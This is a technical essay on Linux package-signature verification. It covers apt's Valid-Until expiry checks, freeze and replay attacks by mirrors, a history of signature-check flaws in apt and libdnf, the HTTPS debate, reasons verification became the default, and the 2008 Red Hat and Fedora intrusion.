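Florian Weimer raised a more basic objection in January 2009. Apt can only compare the expiry date with the computer's own clock, and most computers set their clocks over the network. An attacker who controls the connection can send a false time and make an expired file look current. Lyubimkin, who contributed to apt, asked in reply whether there was a better solution, and nobody seems to have found one. The objection applies to attackers on the network but is weaker for mirrors, since a mirror's operator has no control over its users' clocks.

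A reply in the bug's discussion suggested that apt could also make sure the dates never go backwards. This doesn't depend on the clock, but a publisher's mistake could block updates. If Debian accidentally published a file dated 2038, computers that had seen it would refuse any later file with an earlier date.

Apt now has a check of this kind. Klode writes in *Rejecting SHA1-signed repositories by default (Ubuntu edition)* that when apt receives a Release file with an older Date than the one it has, it ignores that file and behaves as if nothing had changed. This also closes Kinkhorst's gap for any computer with recent lists. A newly installed computer has no earlier date to compare with, so it depends on the expiry date and the clock. Samuel and Cappos later helped build both checks into The Update Framework, a general design for secure software updates.

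### Twenty months without a check

Debian published expiry dates for more than twenty months before apt read them. In June 2010 a Debian developer searched apt's source code for "Valid-Until" and found nothing. Kalnischkies (2010), who worked on apt, replied that he hadn't known of such a feature. Thomas Viehmann had written a patch for it, but the patch was in an abandoned experimental branch. Kalnischkies merged it on June 9 under the title *backport forgotten Valid-Until patch from the obsolete experimental*.

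Apt rejects the file if its Valid-Until time has passed, and reports how long ago it expired. The patch also added a setting, Acquire::Max-ValidTime, that lets users set a shorter limit than the publisher's. The example in the documentation was 864,000 seconds, or ten days, but the code treated the number as days, so anyone who copied the example got a limit far too long to be useful. Vogt (2011) corrected this the following year and added Min-ValidTime, which extends the period for people whose local mirrors update slowly.

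When a file has expired, apt keeps its old lists and prints an error ending "Updates for this repository will not be applied." The computer still doesn't get its updates, but the administrator can see that something is wrong. With or without Valid-Until, an attacker on the network can block updates by cutting the connection, which also causes a visible error. Valid-Until stops an attacker from holding back updates for long without anyone noticing.

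### False alarms

A publisher that uses expiry dates has to keep signing on time, even when it has nothing new to publish. If it is late, users can't easily tell the lapse from an attack. Debian has sometimes been late. In July 2019, Daniel (2019) reported that two of its repositories of debugging files had expired four and a half hours earlier. Fast Track, an additional repository for Debian users, was once almost twelve hours late with its files for Debian 13.

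The field can also make offline computers reject their local copies of a repository. Donis Garcia asked how to remove it from Devuan's stable release because this was happening after a week. Removing it would break the signature, so the user has to turn off the check or extend the period.

Old releases cause the same error permanently. When Debian moves an unsupported release to its archive, it leaves the expiry date in place, and apt then refuses the repository. Debian's *FTP Master* page says that this is not a bug and that Debian won't change it. Users who still need such a release can add `check-valid-until=no` to its entry, which leaves the check on for other repositories. The refusal seems right, since a release that no longer gets security fixes is much like one that an attacker has frozen.

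### How long a freeze can last

To get the longest possible freeze, an attacker saves a top-level file just after the distribution signs it and serves it until it expires. The maximum is therefore the whole validity period:

| Repository | Validity period | Longest freeze without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Debian stable, main suite | No limit | Unlimited |
| Debian stable updates and backports | 7 days | 7 days |
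| Debian testing and unstable | 7 days | 7 days |
| Debian security updates | 10 days | 10 days |
| Ubuntu, all suites | No limit | Unlimited |

The Debian periods are from a list by Wilk (2014), and Debian may have changed some of them since. File dates from 2026 fit the general pattern. The InRelease file for Debian 13's main suite dates from May 16, the day Debian released version 13.5, and the University of Strasbourg mirror was still serving it more than three weeks later, so it can't have had a seven-day limit. Debian signed the files for stable updates and security updates later, on May 30 and May 31 respectively, as it would have to if they expire within days.

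Ten days is a long time for the security repository, because attackers can often work out a flaw from its fix and may do so well before the old list expires. Wilk thought the periods could be shorter and was surprised that the security archive had the longest, but wasn't going to "lose sleep over it".

An unlimited freeze of Debian's main suite does limited harm, because that suite changes only at point releases, every couple of months, and urgent fixes arrive through the security repository. But a computer with a frozen main suite could still miss less urgent fixes, such as version 13.5's correction to how the C library handles DNS responses. An expiry date a few months ahead would limit how long a freeze could last, provided that Debian renewed the metadata file whenever a point release was late.

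### Why Ubuntu has no expiry dates

Ubuntu's case is more serious because the metadata for its security updates has no expiry date either. In May 2026, Launchpad, the system that publishes Ubuntu, had an empty expiry setting for every suite of Ubuntu 24.04, 25.10, 26.04 and the then-unreleased 26.10. Launchpad's release notes up to November 11 list no change to this setting.

Ubuntu sends users to its own server for security updates, so an ordinary mirror can't withhold them by serving old lists. An attacker on the network still can if the computer uses an unencrypted connection. A machine that already has recent lists would miss only the fixes released after them. But a new Ubuntu 24.04 container normally starts without any lists, so it would accept a security list from April 2024 and miss more than two and a half years of fixes.

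Vogt, in *Please support Valid-Until in release files for security.ubuntu.com*, asked for expiry dates around the start of 2011. The plan was to make each file valid for two weeks and sign it again after any week without an update. Launchpad's developers gave the request low importance. Deslauriers (2013), in *Updates*, confirmed that Ubuntu had not implemented the Valid-Until field. One reason Ubuntu developers gave was that an attacker could still serve lists from before the change. However, apt compares dates, which prevents this on any computer that already has newer lists.

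In August 2024 Klode proposed a patch with the same two-week period for security updates. A comment on the patch pointed out that users of retired releases would have to turn off the check, as they do with Debian. Another comment raised the problem of snapshots, which let a company install Ubuntu exactly as it was on a chosen date. A snapshot more than two weeks old would always look expired, and apt doesn't adjust the date when it uses one.

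Launchpad later added an expiry setting for each release and suite, described in Launchpad's *Valid-Until configuration for distribution series*. Its example gives backported packages a 14-day expiry and renews it when seven days remain. The technical work therefore seems to be done, but Ubuntu still has to decide whether to use the setting. The stronger of the two objections concerns snapshots, but apt could handle them by turning off the expiry check only when a user asks for a particular date.

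Until then, an administrator can add the option `valid-until-max=1209600` to the source entry for security updates, which makes apt reject any list more than 14 days old. Ubuntu publishes security fixes so often that false alarms should be rare. The option would not work for the main suite, because Ubuntu doesn't change that suite after a release.

### Which of the attacks still work

Whether a mirror can serve old metadata to dnf depends mainly on whether dnf uses Fedora's metalink. The last column below describes a computer that downloads from a fixed mirror and checks only package signatures, which is still the default.

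| Attack | apt | dnf with metalink | dnf with a fixed mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Only on computers without newer lists, and on Debian only until the list expires | Up to about 3 days back | Yes |
| Freeze | Up to 10 days for Debian's security updates, unlimited for Ubuntu's | About 3 days | Unlimited |
| Mismatched versions | No | No | Yes |
| Extraneous dependencies | No | No | Yes |
| Endless data | Mostly prevented | Harder, because the metalink gives the size of repomd.xml | Possible for repomd.xml |

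The three-day figure, from Fedora Magazine, is shorter than any of Debian's periods. After an emergency fix, Fedora can cut the period to zero, which Debian can't do for a file it has already signed.

If the publisher signs its metadata, turning on `repo_gpgcheck` for a fixed mirror stops attacks that use mismatched versions or extraneous dependencies, but not replay or freeze attacks. For networks of this kind, Samuel and Cappos recommended a single internal mirror that copies from one trusted source. The administrator then only has to check that one machine for missing updates.

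Endless data has turned out to be easier to handle than apt's developers expected. Klode closed the part of Ulen's report about it as impossible to fix, reasoning that nobody can define how long is too long. But the signed metadata already gives the size of every list and package, as the Arizona researchers had pointed out, so apt can stop a download that exceeds it. Apt has no signed size in advance for the top-level file, so it now sets a general limit, which is reasonable for such a small file.

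## Faults in the checking code

Signatures, hashes and expiry dates protect a computer only if its package manager checks them correctly. Apt has had at least six flaws in these checks since 2009, even though the signing scheme was sound. The table lists these flaws, and one in rpm-based systems, by their CVE numbers, which identify publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | What the program got wrong | Fixed in |
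|---|---|---|
| CVE-2009-1358 | Reading the result of a signature check | apt 0.7.21 |
| CVE-2011-1829 | Telling signed text from unsigned text | apt 0.8.15.2 |
| CVE-2016-1252 | Handling an error while separating the two | apt 1.4~beta2 |
| CVE-2018-0501 | Checking the signature after a change of mirror | apt 1.6.4 |
| CVE-2019-3462 | Passing on the hash of a download | apt 1.4.9 (Debian 9) |
| CVE-2021-3445 | Finding the signature in an rpm package | libdnf 0.60.1 |
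| CVE-2026-109518 | Keeping a checked package unchanged | apt 3.0.4 (Debian 13) |

### Accepting expired and revoked keys

Gpgv, which checked signatures for apt before sqv replaced it, reports whether a signature matches the file, and separately whether the key has expired or its owner has revoked it. Until 2009, apt read the wrong part of this report and accepted any signature that matched the file, even if the key was no longer valid.

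Apt used to accept signatures from revoked keys, so a thief could keep using a stolen key after the publisher revoked it, unless the key was also removed from users' computers. Apt 0.7.21 fixed this by also requiring gpgv to report that the key was good.

### Using text that nobody signed

An InRelease file has a marker where the signed text begins and another where the signature begins. Anything outside the signed part could come from anyone, so apt has to ignore it.

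Early versions of apt could verify one part of a file and read another. According to cvelogic's *debian · CVE-2011-1829*, an attacker on the network could get modified packages installed by sending a file that did not start with a signed message. Gpgv verified a signed message found anywhere in the file, while apt read the file from the top. The fix required the signed message to come first.

In 2013 apt's developers had to stop using InRelease files for a while because of a flaw, CVE-2013-1051. Apt then began to split each file into its text and its signature before checking it, but the splitting code also had a flaw. The function that read the file line by line returned the same value when it reached the end of the file and when it ran out of memory, and apt treated both as the end. A check could then succeed on part of a file, and apt could go on to use text that the check had not covered.

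In 2016, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found that apt's checking code did not treat a reading error as a failure (CVE-2016-1252). A small change fixed this. The mistake is easy to make in any language where one return value can have two meanings, and ordinary testing rarely finds it because test files are seldom large enough to exhaust the memory.

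The same trap awaits anyone who writes a script to check a repository. If the script runs gpgv on InRelease and then searches the same file for a hash, it may find a line that an attacker added outside the signed part. It is safer to have gpgv write out the text it verified and to read only that:

```
gpgv --keyring /usr/share/keyrings/debian-archive-keyring.gpg \
     --output Release.verified InRelease &&
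grep ' main/binary-amd64/Packages$' Release.verified
```

The `&&` matters too, since it stops the script from searching the file if the check failed.

### Losing a check along the way

Apt can take a list of mirrors instead of a single address and try the next mirror if the first fails. Debian's *CVE-2018-0501* records that apt 1.6 mishandled the signature check on a fallback mirror's InRelease file. Apt checked the first mirror's file properly but could use the fallback mirror's file without a proper check. An attacker who could make the first download fail could therefore choose which code apt ran next.

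The flaw was short-lived. It affected Ubuntu 18.04, but Debian's stable release at the time still had an older apt, and few people used the feature. Version 1.6.4 restored the check in August 2018.

Other programs can omit a check when they do part of apt's work themselves. Python-apt, which lets Python programs use apt's functions, had three download functions that did not enforce signature checks, according to Miggo's *CVE-2019-15796*. They could download packages from an unsigned repository, which apt itself would have refused to do.

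### Forged reports from the download helper

Apt downloads files through a separate helper program with fewer privileges, so that a flaw in the networking code does not immediately give an attacker control of the computer. The helper calculates each file's hash and sends it to the main program in a plain-text message, with one item per line. The main program compares this hash with the one in the signed lists.

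A web server can redirect a client to another address. apt's download helper copied that address into its message to the main program without removing line breaks. In January 2019 Max Justicz showed that an attacker could use this to add lines to the message, including a false report that a download had finished with the correct hash. The main program would then compare the expected hash with the one in the false report and install the file without checking its actual hash. Linux Today's *Nasty security bug found and fixed in Linux apt* describes the flaw as a way to attack apt from the network.

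The fix for CVE-2019-3462 stops the helper from sending messages that contain control characters such as line breaks. Updating meant downloading the repaired apt with the faulty one, so Debian advised users to turn off redirects for that one update. It also published addresses and hashes for those who preferred to download the packages by hand.

Unfiltered line breaks caused another flaw in 2026, in the client for Ubuntu Pro, Canonical's subscription service. The client writes apt's source entries using text from Canonical's server. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-11386* (2026), an attacker who added line breaks to the server's reply could insert arbitrary content into the source files. The page lists the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. Apt's checks offer little protection because the source entries determine which repositories and keys apt trusts.

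### CVE-2026-109518: replacing a package after the check

On November 4, 2026, Debian, Ubuntu and apt's developers disclosed another flaw that Justicz had found. An attacker who could change apt's HTTP traffic could replace a package that apt had already checked and run their own code with superuser rights. The attacker could be someone running a mirror or proxy, or someone on the network between the user's computer and the server.

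According to The Hacker News, apt's developers say the attack uses redirects and ordinary temporary server errors to make apt retry a download. Digital Matters' *APT Vulnerability CVE-2026-109518* (2026), which summarizes Ubuntu's notices, traces the problem to the way apt reuses hard links when it does this. A hard link is a second name for a file on the same disk. Both names lead to the same contents, so a program that overwrites the file under one name also changes what appears under the other. These commands show the effect on a harmless text file:

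```
echo "checked" > first
ln first second
echo "changed" > second
cat first                 # prints "changed"
```

The advisories don't describe the fault in more detail, but the patch suggests what it was. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в пакетном менеджере APT, позволяющая совершить MITM-атаку для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that apt used to open the file for a download in a mode that empties any existing file of that name. Apt now opens it in exclusive mode, which fails if the name already exists. OpenNET infers that, before the patch, an attacker could overwrite data that apt had hashed during the first attempt, so that apt installed a file that no longer matched the hash.

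The shell has a similar safeguard. After `set -C`, the third command above fails with "cannot overwrite existing file", and `first` still contains the word "checked".

The attack works only if the setting Acquire::Retries is above zero. The default is 3 from Debian 12 and Ubuntu 22.04 onward. On older releases, the attack fails unless someone has raised the setting, but apt's developers warn that many users' scripts may have done so.

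| Release | Exposed by default | Fixed version of apt |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | Yes | 3.0.4 |
| Debian 12 | Yes | 2.6.2 |
| Debian 11 | No | 2.2.5, from apt's developers |
| Ubuntu 26.10 | Yes | 3.3.3ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | Yes | 3.2.1ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Yes | 2.8.4ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | Yes | 2.4.15ubuntu0.1 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 | No | 2.0.12+esm1, for Ubuntu Pro users |
| Ubuntu 18.04 | No | 1.6.19+esm1, for Ubuntu Pro users |

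The faulty code is much older than the default that exposed it, which was to retry failed downloads. Apt's developers published 13 corrected versions, going back to the 1.2 series of about ten years ago, and Ubuntu also fixed apt 1.0.1 in Ubuntu 14.04. Retrying keeps a brief server fault from ruining an update, but turning it on for everyone made a mostly dormant bug reachable on millions of computers. Anyone reviewing that change would have found this hard to see, because the change itself was harmless.

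Apt's developers call the flaw critical. Ubuntu rates it high, one step lower, with a score of 7.7 out of 10. The lower rating is defensible because an attacker has to control the connection while the computer is installing something, though many servers install updates every night at a predictable time. The bug is in apt's shared library, so it also affects aptitude and Ubuntu's graphical update tools. None of the advisories reports an actual attack.

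A computer with the old apt can avoid the flaw while fetching the repair by turning retries off:

```
dpkg-query -W apt
sudo apt -o Acquire::Retries=0 update
sudo apt -o Acquire::Retries=0 upgrade
```

The first command prints the installed version, for comparison with the table.

### Installation images with the old apt

A computer installed from an old image starts with the vulnerable apt, even if existing computers have been updated. Downloading updates is often the first thing it does on the network. On a live image, which runs from a USB stick without installation, a background service may do this before the user can change any settings.

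Debian 13.8, released on November 21, has new images with the repaired apt. *Debian 13.8* (2026), a Russian news item, presents them as Debian's solution to the chicken-and-egg problem. They do solve it, but they seem to have been due anyway, since Debian routinely promises new images with a point release and did so when it announced version 13.7 in September. Users waited 17 days for the 13.8 images. In 2019 Debian published version 9.7 one day after the advisory, with the apt repair as its only security fix, so that new installations would be safe.

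Debian tells users in its announcements that they don't need to throw away old installation media, and Pogorelec repeats this for version 13.8. The advice is fine for most flaws, because the first update removes them, but it is poor when the flaw is in the program that performs that update, unless the user turns off retries or switches to HTTPS beforehand.

Ubuntu's users asked for the same remedy. *Инициатива снизу* ("Initiative from below"), a 2026 Russian report, describes a proposal on Ubuntu's forum for unscheduled new images of Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04. Canonical had not responded by November 12. The main concern was cloud services and test systems that create new machines automatically, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Each new machine starts from the same old image and repeats the risk. Operators of these systems can build an image with the new apt themselves instead of waiting for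 Canonical. Digital Matters gives similar advice for containers, which keep the old apt until someone rebuilds them from a fresh base.

### Signature checks in libdnf and rpm

An rpm package has one header for its signatures and a main header for other information, such as the package's name and dependencies. Libdnf, a library that dnf shares with other package tools, had its own code for checking signatures. Until version 0.60.1, an attacker could get an altered package past this check by putting a signature in the main header (CVE-2021-3445). Libdnf accepted the package because it found a signature, even though that signature didn't cover the altered contents. The attacker still had to get someone to install the package.

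Even with this fault, the hashes would have exposed an altered package downloaded through Fedora's metalink, but nothing would have exposed one from a fixed mirror with unsigned metadata. This is a better argument for turning on `repo_gpgcheck` than most that Fedora's users have made, because it doesn't depend on an exotic attack against certificates.

CVE-2026-2625, which Red Hat also classifies as improper signature verification, appears to be less serious. It seems to concern rpm-sequoia, the library through which rpm uses Sequoia. A malformed package can crash rpm during the signature check, but the package isn't installed. Crashing is better than installing the package, although it can still hold up updates.

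These categories are a poor guide to what went wrong. NIST's *CVE-2011-1829* lists apt's acceptance of unsigned text under "Improper Input Validation", while the rpm crash has a label that sounds like a bypass. An administrator has to read the description to know whether a forged package could pass the check.

### Checking the bytes that will be used

In most of these cases, the program performed a check correctly, but on something other than what it then used. In 2011 it verified one part of a file and read another. In 2019 it compared a hash that wasn't computed from the file. In 2026 it hashed the right file, but too early.

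A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw lets something change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Such flaws can affect permissions as well as files. PackageKit, which many graphical software managers use to install packages, had one from version 1.0.2 until version 1.3.5 fixed it in April 2026. According to Rapid7's *Debian* (2026), an entry in its vulnerability database, an ordinary user could change the flags on a request between PackageKit's check and its action. The user could then install any rpm package as superuser without entering a password.

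Several practices make such flaws less likely. A program can open a file once and use that open file for both hashing and installation, so that pointing the file's name at a different file has no effect. Someone with write access could still change the file itself, so the program should also move it somewhere that the download code can't reach. Apt moves verified lists out of its "partial" directory, but moving a file doesn't protect it if a second name for the same file stays behind. For text, the program should keep only what the signature checker returns and discard the original.

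Package managers could also hash every package again immediately before unpacking it. This would probably have stopped the 2026 attack, provided that no download was still running. It requires reading each package twice, which takes a few seconds per gigabyte on a recent computer and far longer on the old machines whose owners complained about apt's repeated hashing in 2014. A few extra seconds seem acceptable for software that runs as superuser. But a second check written with the same assumptions may have the same gap, so exclusive files are still needed.

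Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.6 Released with Security Fix for Download Verification Bypass* (2026) reports that the version that fixed the 2026 flaw also added property-based tests for package metadata and version numbers, among other things. These tests generate many inputs and check that a stated rule holds for all of them. Such tests are well suited to finding errors in how a program reads a file, such as the one from 2011. They would find the 2026 flaw only if they also simulated a server that misbehaves over several requests, since no single file was malformed.

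### Does apt need HTTPS?

Debian and Ubuntu have traditionally delivered packages over unencrypted HTTP. The argument is that it doesn't matter how a file arrived if apt checks it, and that HTTPS doesn't protect against a malicious mirror. Plain HTTP also lets a company cache one copy of each package for all its computers. Even with HTTPS, an observer can often work out which package someone downloaded from its size alone.

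The argument is right about the design, but it depends on apt having no bugs. Over HTTP, anyone on the network can send data that apt's code handles before verifying anything. All but the first of the apt flaws in the table let such a person bypass the signature, and the first let anyone with an expired or revoked key do so. HTTPS would have limited the possible attackers to people who run a mirror, break into one, or obtain a false certificate.

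Justicz made this case in 2019. He accepted that a malicious mirror could exploit such a bug over HTTPS too, but thought an attack from the network was far more likely. That seems right for someone on a café's wireless network, but less clearly so for a server in a data center, where the route to the mirror is short and the mirror may be the weakest point.

According to Digital Matters, Ubuntu states that HTTPS blocks the 2026 attack. HTTPS surely blocks it when the attacker is on the network, but seems unlikely to when the attacker is a mirror's operator, who controls one end of the encrypted connection and can send the same redirects and errors through it. Administrators who use mirrors they don't run should therefore install the new apt even if all their sources use HTTPS.

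HTTPS can't replace the signatures either. On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the apt advisories, someone demonstrated that the private keys of eMudhra, a certificate authority, had been compromised. Anyone with such keys can issue a certificate for any website. Ubuntu did not trust eMudhra directly, but it trusted two authorities that had vouched for eMudhra. Ubuntu's *eMudhra CA compromise fixes available* announced the removal of both from its list of trusted authorities, which could make some legitimate sites unreachable. A computer set up from an older image would still trust them until its first update.

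During those two weeks, an attacker with eMudhra's keys could have impersonated an HTTPS mirror to a computer with the old list and then exploited the flaw in apt, which was not yet public. Over plain HTTP, the flaw in apt was enough without the keys. The main drawback of HTTPS is the loss of simple caching, and apt has supported HTTPS without an extra package since version 1.5. There is now little reason not to use it on a computer that downloads directly from a public mirror.

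## Why package verification became routine

Many software publishers sign their work, but users seldom check the signatures. Linux distributions appear to be an exception, which makes them an obvious model for other fields. Copying them is useful only if it's clear what they achieved and which parts of their approach were responsible.

### What counts as success

Success here means that a signature check runs in a large share of ordinary installations and can stop them. An ordinary installation is one that a person or script makes through the package manager with the distribution's default settings.

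Counting signatures doesn't show how often users check them. Docker Hub distributes container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that every signature it tested there was good. But Docker users had to turn on checking themselves, through a feature called Docker Content Trust, and Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads used it.

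The number of attacks stopped is no better as a measure. A mirror operator who knows that apt will reject an altered package has little reason to alter one, so an effective check may have almost no attacks to stop.

By this definition, apt was only a partial success until it began refusing unsigned repositories by default. Before that, apt ran the check, but anyone could press "y" to continue.

### What anyone has measured

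Nobody seems to have measured how often apt or dnf checks signatures in practice. Debian's Popularity Contest, a voluntary survey with data from 132,603 computers, records which packages people install and use, but not whether apt checked a signature or whether someone had turned the check off.

The closest measurement is indirect. In *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) searched 50,323 public scripts for Ansible and Chef, tools that set up servers automatically, for risky coding patterns. Between 1.0% and 3.8% of the scripts, depending on the collection, downloaded something without checking it. One example gives the address of the signing key for EPEL, a repository of extra packages for RHEL, and then sets gpgcheck to false. *GLITCH* (2022), which used a different detection tool, found unchecked downloads in at most 1.4% of scripts.

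These low figures are encouraging but weak evidence. They combine disabled gpgcheck settings with archives downloaded from websites without a hash check. One script may set up a single test machine or ten thousand servers. In a small manual check, 20 to 30% of the cases flagged by Rahman and colleagues' tool were false alarms. The tool also searched for gpgcheck and .rpm files but not for apt's settings or .deb files, so the results provide almost no information about Debian or Ubuntu.

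Package verification likely became routine because it is on by default. Apt refuses unsigned repositories, and dnf on Fedora and RHEL checks package signatures. Turning either check off takes some effort and gains most people nothing. Probably well over 90% of package installs from the distributions' own repositories are verified, but this is a guess based on the default settings.

### Six possible causes

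Several features of distribution signing could explain why the checks run so often:

- The check is on by default.
- The right keys are on the computer from the start.
- One organization signs for thousands of packages, so a few keys are enough.
- The package manager doesn't ask the user anything.
- It refuses to continue if the check fails.
- The publisher soon hears about a broken signature, because every user's computer checks it.

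Debian's main repository has all six, so it can't show which of them matter. Cases that lack some of them are more informative:

| Check | On by default | How the key arrives | Question to the user | Share of installations checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apt, Debian's repository | Yes | With the system | None | Nearly all |
| apt, third-party repository | Yes | The user or a downloaded package adds it | None after setup | Nearly all after setup |
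| dnf, metadata signature on Amazon Linux | No | With the system | "Is this ok?", default No | Probably few |
| debsig-verify on Debian | No | The user adds it | None | Almost none |
| Docker Content Trust | No | Docker's client downloads it | None | Under 0.05% |

Only the last figure is a measurement. The others are estimates from the defaults.

### The package signatures that Debian doesn't use

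Debsig-verify checks signatures inside .deb files, much as dnf does for rpm packages. Debian's *README* for the tool says it can complement repository signatures or verify a package separated from its repository. The tool is still maintained, and Debian's *debsig-verify* page lists version 0.34, but Debian 13 configures dpkg not to use it. The configuration file, *dpkg.cfg*, contains the line "no-debsig" and a comment explaining that debsig-verify would otherwise reject every package, since Debian doesn't put signatures inside them.

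Christian (2005), in *debsig-verify v dpkg.cfg*, reported that after debsig-verify was installed on a new system, every further package installation failed. Christian asked whether debsig-verify ought to work or whether Debian should add a no-debsig line, which it has since done.

A few outside publishers do sign their .deb files. 1Password, which makes a password manager, gives users four commands that tell debsig-verify which key to accept. On a standard Debian system these commands have no effect on installation, because dpkg never calls debsig-verify. If a user with the tool installed removes the no-debsig line, dpkg will reject Debian's own packages. The user can still check 1Password's file by hand, but cannot easily make the check routine for just one publisher. Apt and dnf avoid this problem because their settings can differ between repositories.

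The default is only partly to blame for this. Debian already protects its packages through the signed top-level file, so a second signature would add little for people who use apt. Fedora doesn't sign its top-level file, so it has more need of package signatures. A signature inside a package also changes the file, so someone who rebuilds the package from source no longer gets an identical copy. For this reason, one participant in *end-to-end signed debs. debsign, debsig and dpkg-sig*, a forum discussion among users of the Whonix operating system, thinks Debian is highly unlikely ever to adopt such signatures.

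The clearest lesson from package managers is that refusing unsigned packages helps only when nearly all genuine packages are signed. Before then, it just breaks installations, and users remove the check. Apt avoided this by warning about unsigned packages for a long time before refusing them.

### What one line or one question can do

Two incidents in dnf come closer to an experiment, because very little else changed. In one, Fedora 41's configuration lost a line, and dnf stopped checking packages from any repository without its own gpgcheck setting. The repositories, keys and users stayed the same.

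On Amazon Linux, dnf prompts for confirmation before importing the key for metadata checks. With the check turned on, an unattended update skips the repository because nobody is there to answer the prompt. AWS notes that programs that use dnf as a Python library never get the prompt. The library imports the key, and the update works. The signature and key are the same in both cases, so the unattended update misses the repository only because of the prompt.

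Neither case shows how many people would turn on a check that is off by default. The best available figure is Docker's 0.05%, though it comes from a different community. It shows that a good design isn't enough if users have to turn it on, because Docker Content Trust used The Update Framework, which Samuel and Cappos helped to build and which protects against old metadata better than Ubuntu's repositories do.

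Fedora's unsigned repomd.xml is a less useful comparison. Fedora's metalink already provides most of the protection that a metadata signature would, so Fedora's developers had a reason unrelated to users' habits to leave signature checking off.

### When the user has to fetch the key

Apt automatically checks a third-party repository the same way it checks Debian's, and refuses it if the check fails. But the third-party repository's key doesn't come with the system. 1Password's manual instructions, for example, tell users to fetch and install the key themselves.

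It is easy to make mistakes when writing instructions for installing a repository's signing key. GnuPG's developers publish a repository for Debian 13, and one version of their instructions saved the key in a format that Debian doesn't support. The first person to reply to the report on GnuPG's bug tracker suspected Debian's new signature checker, sqv, but Debian answered that the fault was in the instructions. GnuPG is the best-known OpenPGP program, so if its developers can make this mistake, smaller publishers probably will too.

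Many publishers set up package verification for their users. Installing 1Password's .deb file also adds the company's repository and key, so apt checks all later updates automatically. Google's Linux packages do the same. The first package is the weak point, because only the HTTPS connection protects it. Google suggests adding its key by hand beforehand to verify that download, but probably very few people do.

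A missing key therefore doesn't seem to make checking rare once the repository is in place, though it does make the first step harder or less safe. This evidence has an important gap, because people who add a third-party repository have already decided they want the program. Nobody seems to have counted those who gave up at the key or found a way around it.

### How publishers find out about bad signatures

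dannux, in *The repository ' stable InRelease' is not signed*, told 1Password's support forum that apt was refusing its repository. The company replied that there had been a fault with a signing key, which it had fixed, and apologized for answering late. Publishers evidently don't always respond at once. But the fault couldn't stay hidden, since it stopped people from installing the product.

Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, lacks that pressure. It requires publishers to sign their packages, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found that nearly all of them do, but only 68.5% of the signatures were good. The Maven program doesn't check signatures when it downloads a package, so a publisher whose key has expired or was never published may not find out for years.

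Docker had a similar problem with the certificates for its own official images. Its client stored certificates and never refreshed them, which made them impractical to replace. The oldest certificates began to expire in August 2025, ten years after the system's launch, and Docker advised users who had turned on the check to turn it off. Docker will shut down the service on December 8, 2026. Debian's first key change also went badly, but Debian repaired its system instead of abandoning it. One likely reason is that many more people ran into Debian's problem. Docker's system also relied on outside software that nobody maintained anymore.

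Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a package-hosting site's rules had a large effect on how many packages were signed, but they detected no effect from news of major attacks. Starting was the hard part, and maintainers who had signed once tended to continue. A distribution's central team has to start only once for all its packages. The study's conclusions depend on assuming that maintainers behave similarly across sites whose users differ in many ways, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from the rules.

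The cases suggest that verifying packages by default matters most, and that this works only because a single signer can cover every package. Asking users an unnecessary question can make both ineffective. Keys shipped with the system matter mainly for the first installation, and feedback keeps the signatures working afterwards.

### The case for curation

A rival explanation is that distributions succeeded because they control what enters their archives. Debian, for example, accepts uploads only from vetted maintainers, and users trust the archive because of that vetting. On this view, the automatic signature check is useful but secondary.

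If curation explains why checks are common, people should check signatures from a well-run archive even when they have to turn the check on themselves, and should mostly ignore signatures from archives that nobody vets. If defaults explain it, checks should be common wherever the software runs them automatically, regardless of who chose the packages.

The evidence favors defaults over curation as the reason verification became routine. Apt checks 1Password's repository as strictly as Debian's, although Debian has no say in what 1Password publishes. Amazon decides what goes into Amazon Linux, but dnf does not check the metadata signature there unless an administrator turns the check on. Docker's official images are also curated. Docker gives no separate figure for them, but an ordinary download skipped the check for them as for any other image.

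Curation better explains how much protection a successful check gives. apt treats a valid signature on a malicious third-party repository the same as one on Debian's. Debian Wiki's *Instructions for using a third-party repository* advises people not to add a repository if they don't trust its maintainers, and explains how to limit a repository to the packages they expect from it. If the curation explanation is right, a site that accepts uploads from anyone could sign everything automatically, have every download checked, and distribute as much malware as before. Model hubs should take this prediction seriously. Curation isn't a complete defense either, as the xz back door showed.

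The two explanations overlap. Debian curates its archive and also supplies apt, so it could install the keys and turn on signature checking without persuading another organization. Control over both may have mattered more for the defaults than anyone's judgment about individual packages. Third-party publishers benefit too, since their users already have a package manager that requires signatures.

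### The 2008 intrusion at Red Hat and Fedora

In August 2008, intruders broke into computers at Red Hat and at Fedora, the community distribution that Red Hat sponsors. At Red Hat, an intruder obtained signatures on OpenSSH packages for RHEL 4 and RHEL 5, two versions of the company's commercial system, according to Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008).

Because the bad packages had valid signatures, Red Hat had to publish a script that listed them. The script, signed by Red Hat's security team, searched a computer for these packages and printed "ALERT" if it found one. Users could also give it package files, and it would compare their signatures with the list. Red Hat also released replacement OpenSSH packages, which fixed an unrelated minor flaw too. Neither notice announced a new signing key. According to the public vulnerability record CVE-2008-3844, no copies of the bad packages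 were known to be in circulation as of August 27.

The intruder at Fedora came close to getting the package signing key but apparently didn't get it. *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields, 2009) describes how the intruder copied an administrator's SSH key, which had no passphrase, from a computer outside Fedora, used it to log in to Fedora's systems, and then built and installed altered versions of OpenSSH and rpm. These could have captured the signing key's passphrase the next time someone signed a package.

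An administrator had last signed packages at 1:00 on August 12, almost seven hours before the first change in Fedora's timeline. The altered rpm was installed at 22:31 that evening. Twenty minutes later, a scheduled task failed and sent the administrators an error message, and they noticed that the installed packages had changed. Fedora was lucky, since this error message, not a signature check, led to the discovery.

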